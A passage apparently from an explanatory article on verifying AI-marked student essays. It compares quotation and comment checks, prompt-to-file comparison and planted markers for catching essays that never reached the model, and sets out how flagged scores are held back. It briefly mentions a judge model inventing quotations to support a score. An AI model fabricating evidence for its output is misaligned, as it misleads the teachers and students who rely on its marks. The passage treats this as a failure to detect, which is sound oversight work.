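The comment check catches most of the missing essays, but more than three quarters of its flags are wrong because essays that arrived outnumber missing ones 49 to 1. Flagging essays that fail either check catches less than one more missing essay than the quotation check alone, and causes nearly 50 more false alarms. Flagging only essays that fail both checks makes almost every flag correct, but misses nearly 6 of the 19 missing essays that the quotation check catches. In practice the errors would overlap, since a badly extracted essay could fail both checks.

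It is better to use the quotations alone and then open the saved prompt for each of the 29 flagged essays. At two minutes each, this takes about an hour. The comments can help a person understand a flag, but they shouldn't cancel one.

The check that takes the least work should come first. If a program compares every prompt with the original file before sending it, it might stop 18 of the 20 requests. The quotation check would then catch 1.9 of the remaining 2 and still wrongly flag about 10. The share of flags that are right would fall from 66% to 16%, but the department would have about 12 flags to investigate instead of 29, and on average 0.1 invented marks would remain instead of 1.

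A sensible order for the whole process is:

1. Before marking begins, try altered copies, blank runs and swapped runs on a sample. Repeat them after any change to the model or the template.
2. Before each request, compare the prompt with the student's file and stop any request that doesn't match.
3. In each reply, require quotations from the beginning, middle and end. Add planted markers if other software handles the files and the department can't see the final prompt.
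4. Search for the quotations in the original file, and hold back the scores of any essays that fail.

### Scores that fail a check

When a score is flagged, a marking program could replace the four scores with "unverified" and keep the original reply in a log. The flagged score shouldn't become a zero or stay in the spreadsheet while somebody investigates. The fact-checking system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) is a good model. Its judge has to cite passages for its verdict, and if the judge's own assessment of those passages doesn't support the verdict, a program replaces the verdict with "not enough information". The system counts replies in the wrong format separately, as operational failures.

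The next step depends on the saved prompt. If the essay is missing or incomplete, the department fixes the delivery problem and marks the essay in a new session. If the essay is there and the quotation differs only in a hyphen or a corrected spelling, the score can stand, but the program's matching rules need fixing. If the essay is there but the judge invented the quotation, a person should mark the essay. Asking the judge again until a quotation matches would hide the failure and would not explain the score.

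If several flags occur close together, the program should instead stop marking. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, five or more flags among the first 50 essays would occur by chance in fewer than one in 5,000 batches if every essay had arrived. That many flags would justify stopping before the program marks the other 950.
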